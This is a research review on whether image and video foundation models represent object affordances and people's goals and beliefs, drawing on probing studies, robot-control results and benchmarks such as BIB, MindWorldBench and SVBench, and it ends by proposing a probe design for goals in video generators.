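An object's shape and the way people touch it are separate clues to what it affords. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) looked for both in image generators (Stable Diffusion and Flux) and image encoders (the DINO models, CLIP, SigLIP and SAM). None of these models produces video.

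To test shape, they trained linear probes to label parts of tools with one of seven affordances. The models that an earlier study found best at representing 3D shape also gave the best labels. Adding estimates of depth and surface direction improved the labels considerably for CLIP and SigLIP but barely for DINOv2, probably because DINOv2's activations already contain much of that information.

In DINOv3, the activations for a mug's handle resembled those for other rings, whatever their colour or material. The resemblance faded when the whole object was visible and wasn't a cup. So the encoder responds to a useful shape, and the object's category can override that response, but the results don't show that the encoder represents whether a finger would fit through the ring.

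To test contact, they prompted an image-editing version of Flux to add, for example, a hand holding a knife, and recorded the attention map for the word "hold". The maps usually highlighted the right part of the object, sometimes even when the hand failed to appear. On a standard set of photographs, the maps scored 0.271 for similarity to heat maps marked by people, where 1 is a perfect match. Combining the maps with part shapes from DINOv3 raised the score to 0.326, without any training on affordances. LOCATE, which was trained on examples of people using objects, scored 0.372.

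The improvement suggests that the encoder and the generator contribute different information. But the correct regions are defined for a typical human user, so a model can do well by learning where people usually touch things. Zhang, Li and Zhang expect video generators to combine both kinds of information, because generating a believable interaction seems to require them, but they didn't test this.

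*Diffusion Models are Open-World Affordance Learners* (2025) also uses an image generator, keeping it frozen and training a decoder to find affordances from its activations. The input pictures already show people using the objects, so they contain much of the answer before the generator processes them.

### Beyond geometry and motion

Earlier studies of video generators found that their activations were good for predicting depth and camera movement but poor for recognising meaning. Affordances involve both geometry and meaning, since a knife's edge matters because of what cutting does. In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) found that newer generators do better. As Google DeepMind researchers, they had access to Veo 3's activations. They froze the model, gave it a generic prompt so that the text wouldn't reveal the answer, and trained a decoder with one attention block to recognise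 actions from the activations.

The test had 174 kinds of action, some of which differ only in detail, such as pouring something and pretending to pour it. The decoder got 72.6% right with Veo 3, about the same as with V-JEPA (72.2%) and far more than with V-WALT, an older video generator (59.7%). All three used the same kind of decoder, so the decoder alone can't explain Veo 3's lead over V-WALT. But the two generators differ in many ways, including their training data.

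The results for captioning were more mixed. A small language model described the action clips much better from Veo 3's activations than from those of SigLIP, an image encoder trained on captions. The scores for agreement with human captions were 289.5 and 204.5. On photographs of everyday scenes, SigLIP scored higher, 118.5 to 102.0, even after King and colleagues doubled Veo's input resolution.

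This is good evidence that a generator's activations contain more than geometry and simple motion. It is only indirect evidence of affordances, because the clips already show the action. Recognising that someone is pouring from a jug is easier than working out, before anyone touches it, that a particular person could lift it and pour.

### Robot control as a test

If a small decoder can turn a frozen video generator's activations into successful robot actions, those activations must contain information useful for acting. Most current systems train the video model along with the decoder, which makes this hard to judge.

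*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies Fast-WAM, a robot controller that joins a pretrained video transformer to a second transformer that outputs actions. The video transformer processes the current camera image once, and the action transformer reads the video transformer's activations at every layer. During training the system also learns to predict future frames, but it doesn't generate them when controlling the robot.

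When Fast-WAM's training included future prediction, linear probes could recover more information about upcoming changes from its deeper layers. But Fast-WAM hardly used the part of this information that the robot's own pose and action didn't explain, since erasing that part changed its actions less than starting from different noise did.

The paper's own system, RelayWAM, adds 35 million parameters that pass information from the middle and later video layers to the action transformer. With these added, the same erasure clearly changed the actions. The table shows success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as the camera angle, lighting and layout.

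| Training and design | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 81.9% | 46.3% |
| With future prediction (Fast-WAM) | 97.6% | 51.5% |
| Actions only, with added layers | 96.3% | 56.4% |
| Future prediction and added layers (RelayWAM) | 98.2% | 72.0% |

On LIBERO-Plus, future prediction added 5.2 percentage points without the new layers and 15.6 with them. Learning to predict what happens next can therefore help a robot act, provided the part that chooses the actions can use what was learned. But the new layers alone added 10.1 points, so success depends in large part on how the controller is built.

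The table also can't show how much the video model had learned before robot training, because all four versions started from a pretrained video model and training on robot actions changed its weights. Another controller, OpenVLA-OFT, reached 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus without any future prediction, so a high score doesn't require a video generator. A cleaner test would freeze the generator, as King and colleagues did, and compare how well the same small decoder performs on the generator's activations, on the VAE latent and on the activations of an untrained copy of the network.

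Success can also depend heavily on familiar scenes. On LIBERO-PRO, a harder test, RelayWAM succeeded only 1.4% of the time when objects were in new positions. *IronMan* (2026) reports a video-action model that scored 79.1% on LIBERO-Plus, 10.4 points above the best comparable system. On RoboTwin, another set of simulated tasks, the model's success rate was 79.4% in familiar conditions and 12.1% in unfamiliar ones. A robot may fail because it can't carry out the right movement, but these drops make it risky to infer a general grasp of affordances from a high score.

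None of these experiments changed the robot's body while keeping the scene fixed. Suppose a robot with a gripper that opens 8 centimetres is presented with a 6-centimetre mug and a 10-centimetre box. A decoder trained with that gripper could learn to avoid wide objects without representing the gripper's size. With a gripper that opens 12 centimetres, the system should treat the box as graspable too. If it needs a new decoder trained on the wider gripper's limits to do so, the video model may be supplying the box's width while the decoder determines whether the robot can grasp it.

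## The intentions of people and other agents

An adult next to a chair might sit on it, stand on it to change a light bulb or carry it into another room. Their choice depends on their intent, which is the goal that explains and predicts their actions when combined with their beliefs. Beliefs matter because someone who wants to sit down won't walk to a chair they don't know about.

A model can often predict people's movements without representing intent, by continuing their earlier motion. Someone who has walked towards a chair for two seconds will probably keep going for a third. Testing whether a model represents intent therefore requires scenes where the person's goal and earlier movement suggest different outcomes.

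### When the wall disappears

Suppose an agent and its target are 4 metres apart with a wall between them. The shortest way round takes the agent 1.5 metres to the side at the halfway point, so the path is 2 × √(2² + 1.5²) = 5 metres long. The agent takes this detour several times, and then someone removes the wall. A model that represents the agent as moving efficiently towards a goal predicts the straight 4-metre path, which the agent has never taken, while a model that repeats familiar motion predicts the 5-metre detour.

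Infants seem to expect an agent to take a straight path to its goal when nothing is in the way. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1995 experiment in which 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. Once the obstacle was gone, the infants were surprised if the small circle still jumped, even though a jump looked more like what they had seen before than a straight path did. Infants who had watched an agent move inefficiently from the start formed no expectation about how it would move.

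BIB turns such experiments into tests for computers, using simple shapes that move around a grid. Each episode shows eight trials and then an expected or an unexpected ending. A model passes if its largest prediction error is higher for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing would score 50% on average. One of the models tested was a small network that predicted the next video frame.

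| What the model should expect | Score |
|---|---|
| An agent stops taking a detour when the wall no longer requires it | 99.2% |
| This applies only to agents that were efficient before | 50.1% |
| An agent goes to its preferred object even when that object has moved | 47.6% |
| An agent fetches a key if a barrier blocks its target, but not otherwise | 62.9% |

The other scores suggest that the network achieved the first with a simple rule rather than by representing goals. When there were two objects, it predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer one, whatever the agent had chosen before. A network could pass the detour test with a rule such as "agents go straight to the nearest object", without inferring anything about a particular agent. The detour test therefore needs a second object, and an agent with a known preference for the one further away.

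No results on this test seem to exist for large video generators. Generators that accept only a still image couldn't take it in this form, because they couldn't be shown the earlier trials, which reveal the agent's goal.

### Inverse planning

Planning means working out what to do to reach a goal. Inverse planning infers the goal from the actions by estimating, for each possible goal, how likely an efficient agent with that goal would be to act as observed.

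Suppose someone in a room is heading for either the door (A) or the window (B), and both are equally likely at first. The person takes a step that has probability 0.8 under goal A and 0.3 under goal B. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A\mid\text{step}) = \frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.3\times0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.55}\approx 0.73$$

A second step with the same probabilities raises this to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.88.

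The surroundings affect these probabilities. Perhaps the first step went sideways because a table stood between the person and the door. Without the table, a sideways step would be an unlikely way to reach the door, with a probability of, say, 0.1. The probability of A would then be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25. The movement is the same with or without the table, so a model that infers goals from movement alone has to give the same answer in both cases.

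Beliefs make the problem harder, because the same action can follow from different combinations of goal $g$ and belief $b$:

$$P(g,b\mid\text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions}\mid g,b)\,P(g,b)$$

Someone who opens an empty box may want a ball and wrongly believe that it is inside, or may just want the box.

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, tested a full version of inverse planning called SIMPLE. They used PHASE, a set of 500 animations in which two simple shapes move around, push objects, and help or hinder each other. There are 36 possible goals. SIMPLE proposes goals, a relationship and physical strengths for the two agents, then runs a planner and a physics engine to see how such agents would move. It prefers proposals whose simulated positions $\hat s_t$ are close to the observed positions $s_t$:

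$$P(\text{observed motion}\mid\text{proposal}) \propto e^{-\beta\sum_t \lVert s_t-\hat s_t\rVert}$$

On 100 test videos, people identified the agents' goals correctly 78% of the time. SIMPLE's accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs in three of the four kinds of scene. It had the most trouble when two agents competed for one object, scoring 59% to people's 76%. A neural network called SocialGNN did far worse in those scenes and got none of the relationships right. It often labeled a tug-of-war as cooperation, presumably because two agents pulling on one object move together much as two agents carrying it do.

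SIMPLE has a large advantage over a video generator because it receives the exact positions of everything in the scene and has a physics engine. This kind of inverse planning requires a world state, a transition function and a planner. But Ying and colleagues point out that one could train an ordinary network to reproduce its results without running simulations, so a generator could predict the right goal without containing a planner.

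### Acting on a stated belief

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether video generators account for the mental states of the people they show. Each test gives a model an image of a scene and a text that describes what a person in it perceives, believes or desires but doesn't mention an action. For example, if a man believes that an object is in a certain box, the video should show him opening that box, even if it is empty.

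The benchmark has 744 prompts for 372 images. Paired prompts use the same image but change the person's mental state, for example from a true belief to a false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether the person does what the mental state implies (intention accuracy) and whether the rest of the scene stays consistent with the facts. On 100 videos, its judgments matched the majority of ten human experts 92% of the time for intention accuracy and 89% for consistency.

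| Model | Intention accuracy | Scene stays consistent | Commonsense plausibility (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 59.5% | 61.4% | 4.0 |
| Kling V3 | 47.2% | 66.3% | 4.2 |
| Wan 2.6 | 39.0% | 59.9% | 4.3 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 29.3% | 52.9% | 4.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 28.7% | 54.0% | 4.4 |
| CogVideoX | 27.7% | 54.2% | 4.0 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 23.0% | 68.3% | 4.5 |
| LongCat-Video | 22.2% | 65.1% | 4.6 |
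| Runway Gen-4 | 18.6% | 49.4% | 3.9 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 13.0% | 32.5% | 3.8 |
| LTX-2.3 | 11.9% | 58.7% | 4.5 |

LTX-2.3 has the lowest intention accuracy but one of the highest plausibility scores. A video in which the person does something irrelevant, or hardly moves, can be plausible and still fail on intention. A low intention score may therefore show only that a model does little when the prompt contains no action.

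If the two prompts for an image call for different actions, a model that ignores the mental state can get at most one of them right on average, so its expected score is at most 50%. Veo's 59.5% on 744 prompts is too far above that to be chance, so Veo must respond to the stated mental state at least some of the time. The other ten scores are below 50% and aren't enough on their own to show this.

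The paired results can't settle the matter because they contradict the accuracies in the table. Li and colleagues report that Wan 2.6 got both prompts right in 51.1% of pairs, which would require an accuracy on single prompts of at least 51.1%, but the table gives 39.0%. LTX-2.3 got both right in 8.3% of pairs and neither in 47.9%, which implies an accuracy of about 30%, but the table gives 11.9%. Most of the published paired percentages are possible with 48 pairs but not with 372, so they probably come from a smaller and easier sample.

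A breakdown that combines the action with the state of the scene has the same problem. In that breakdown, Wan 2.2 gets both right in 34.8% of videos, but in the main table it gets the action right in only 28.7%. Neither set of figures is a safe basis for comparing models.

Li and colleagues also describe an "omniscient bias", in which models often make a person act on the true state of the scene instead of what the person believes. This is plausible, since the image shows the true state and the belief appears only in the text. But Veo scored 58.3% on beliefs and 61.6% on desires, which should depend less on what the person knows. If the bias were Veo's main problem, the gap would probably be larger. Li and colleagues don't report how often people with a false belief go to the object's true location, which would measure the bias directly.

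Even a perfect score would show only that a model can use a mental state described in words, not that it can infer one from how someone moves. Some of the reasoning may also happen outside the video model, in a language model that rewrites the prompt. In the classic false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) traces success on such stories to general-purpose parts, including one that detects a divergence and later attention heads that retrieve the original or the updated location. The language model rewriting the prompt could do the same and pass on an instruction to open the box. More simply, the video model could show the person reaching for whatever container the prompt mentions, so a good control would mention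 both containers equally often.

### Social scenes without stated thoughts

*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that describe people's visible behaviour rather than their thoughts. In one prompt, a woman repeatedly reaches for a pen under a table and can't get it, while a boy stands nearby and watches. If the model has the boy fetch the pen, it has added an action that fits her goal.

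Eight generators received 135 prompts covering 15 such tasks, including following someone's gaze and reaching around an obstacle. Sora 2 Pro had the highest average score, 79.6%, followed by Veo 3.1 at 72.4%, and LTX-1.0 had the lowest, 27.6%. These scores are hard to compare with those of MindWorldBench because each is the average of five yes-or-no checks. Two of the checks are whether the video is visually stable and whether it has the right people and objects, so a video can score 40% without showing any sign of a goal.

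The prompts also sometimes give away the answer. Peng and colleagues show how they remove mental states from a prompt by rewriting one in which a woman "decides to help" a man reach a book. In the new version, she notices him and walks toward the shelf, which is already most of the action.

A model could also have learned that bystanders in videos usually help. Pairs of videos would be a better test here too. The woman could drop the pen by accident in one video and throw it away in the other, then look at it in the same way in both. The boy should return it only in the first. *SVBench* puts the Sally-Anne test, and a test that contrasts intended and accidental actions, in a separate set for generators that can make longer videos.

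### Routes, goals and relationships in activations

No published work appears to probe a video generator's activations for a character's goal. The closest work on generators is about routes. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) prompted Wan 2.2 to move an elf through a maze to a gift and, during denoising, decoded the model's prediction of the finished clip. After 5 of 40 steps, the map of where motion occurred in the predicted clip was already 93% similar to the final map.

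The route depended mostly on the starting noise. Adding fresh noise partway through changed the motion map by at most 25%, while using a different starting sample changed it by 68%. The elf's goal was the same every time, yet with randomly chosen starting noise the model solved only 40.7% of the smallest mazes and 1.8% of the largest. Newman and colleagues call this early commitment to a plan, but the route the model settles on may have little to do with the goal, so a probe that predicts the route doesn't necessarily detect intent.

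The evidence that models represent goals is better for models that predict actions. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks on recordings of agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. The recordings contained observations and actions but no goals or rewards. In a grid world, a linear probe could still decode the agent's current subgoal. The probe's confidence rose as the agent's movements revealed more, as it would with inverse planning.

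Kobayashi and colleagues also steered the agent. For each subgoal $g$, they trained a matrix $U^{(g)}$ that changes the activations $e$ at one layer, while the rest of the network stayed frozen:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)}e$$

Switching these matrices on in a new order made the agent complete longer sequences of subgoals than any in its training. Steering worked best near the middle of the network, although subgoals remained readable up to the last layer. The best layer for a probe may therefore not be the best one for an intervention.

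The matrices learned from labelled behaviour, so they may have added something that the network didn't have. A second experiment makes this less likely. A controller that received no subgoal labels learned to switch at almost exactly the moments when the agent changed subgoals, but only if the pretrained network stayed frozen. When the controller and network trained together, the controller usually switched just once, at the start.

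Training strongly pushed these networks to represent goals, because their main task was to predict the agent's next action. A video generator has to predict every pixel and usually receives no record of actions. In most videos, an agent's goal also affects only a small part of the picture.

Video encoders contain some social information before any special training, but not much. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2026) trained a probe on V-JEPA 2.1's activations to classify PHASE animations as friendly, neutral or adversarial. The probe was right 55% of the time. Random guessing would score 33%, and always answering "friendly" should score about 40%, since that is the share of PHASE videos that are friendly.

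Garcia and Isik then fine-tuned the encoder on human judgments of which of three short clips of people was the odd one out. The probe's accuracy on the animations rose to 81%, close to average human agreement of about 83%. This transfer from real people to moving triangles is impressive. They conclude that the social information was already latent in the encoder and that fine-tuning made it usable. But fine-tuning may have taught the encoder something new, even though it changed fewer than 2% of the parameters. A relationship is also a much coarser category than a goal, since two agents can be friendly while carrying a ball to any of the four corners.

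Labels that sound like intentions can depend on physical cues instead. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, tested whether encoders recognise pretended actions, such as pretending to pick something up. V-JEPA did better than VideoMAE in nearly all of the 22 categories. Its lead was largest where the main clue was a lack of contact, such as a hand closing on nothing, which an encoder can detect without representing an intention to deceive.

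Predicting what people will do next doesn't isolate an understanding of their goals either. For cooking videos, *VL-JEPA* (2025) reports that V-JEPA 2's five best guesses included the correct next action 39.7% of the time one second ahead and 8.2% ten seconds ahead. Accuracy would drop like this if the encoder only continued the current movement, but it might also drop if the encoder had identified the dish, because a cook can do the remaining steps in different orders.

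### A test for goals in a video generator

A test for intent could use an agent with a known preference, as BIB does. In the first part of each clip, the agent chooses twice between a red cup and a blue cup. In the second part, it walks towards a point midway between the cups, and the clip stops before the agent turns. The generator then continues the video.

The walk must be identical for both goals, because people's movements reveal their intentions before they carry them out. Zunino, Cavazza and colleagues (2017), in *What Will I Do Next?*, recorded 17 people reaching for a bottle to pour from it, pass it, drink from it or put it in a box. They cut each recording at the moment of the grasp. A linear classifier using measurements of the hand's movement identified the intention 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe that did equally well on a generator's activations might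 be detecting only wrist height. Rendering every walk from the same animation would remove this clue.

The cups should also swap places in half of the clips:

| Earlier choice | Red cup's position | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Left | Left |
| Red | Right | Right |
| Blue | Left | Right |
| Blue | Right | Left |

With equal numbers of each, the goal is unrelated to the coming turn and to where the cups are, so a probe that reads only the turn would get the goal right half the time.

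The probe should be linear and read only the agent's tokens during the walk. The pixels there are the same for both goals, so the input baseline should score 50%, and a higher baseline score would mean that the input leaks the goal. A more powerful probe with access to the whole clip could decode the earlier choice instead. The maze results suggest reading the activations in the first few denoising steps, before the route has formed.

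Through attention, the agent's later tokens could still store the fact that it took the red cup, which is a memory of an event rather than a goal. Researchers could test for this by adding clips in which a wall blocks access to the blue cup. The agent would then probably take the red cup whichever it prefers, so inverse planning would leave the two goals about equally likely. If the probe still gives red as high a probability as it does without the wall, it is probably detecting which cup the agent last took.

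With 100 clips of each kind and 80 of the 400 held out, accuracy from guessing has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, so a score of 60% would be weak evidence. Training a separate probe for each of 30 blocks at each of 10 denoising steps would produce 300 probes, and some would score well by luck. Researchers should therefore choose the best probe using different clips from those used to report its accuracy.

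As with mass, steering is only worth trying if the generator's ordinary continuations depend on the earlier choice. If they do, researchers could push the agent's activations from "blue" towards "red", starting in the middle layers, and compare the result with random pushes of the same size. The agent should then turn towards the red cup whichever side it is on. An edit that only changed the direction of motion would send the agent the same way wherever the cup was. If a wall stands in front of the red cup, the agent should walk around the wall.

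The same scene can test whether the generator represents the agent's beliefs if someone swaps the cups while the agent's back is turned. An agent that wants the red cup should go to where it last saw that cup, and change course only when it sees that the cup has moved. If the generated agent goes straight to the cup's new position, the generator may represent the agent's goal but not its belief.
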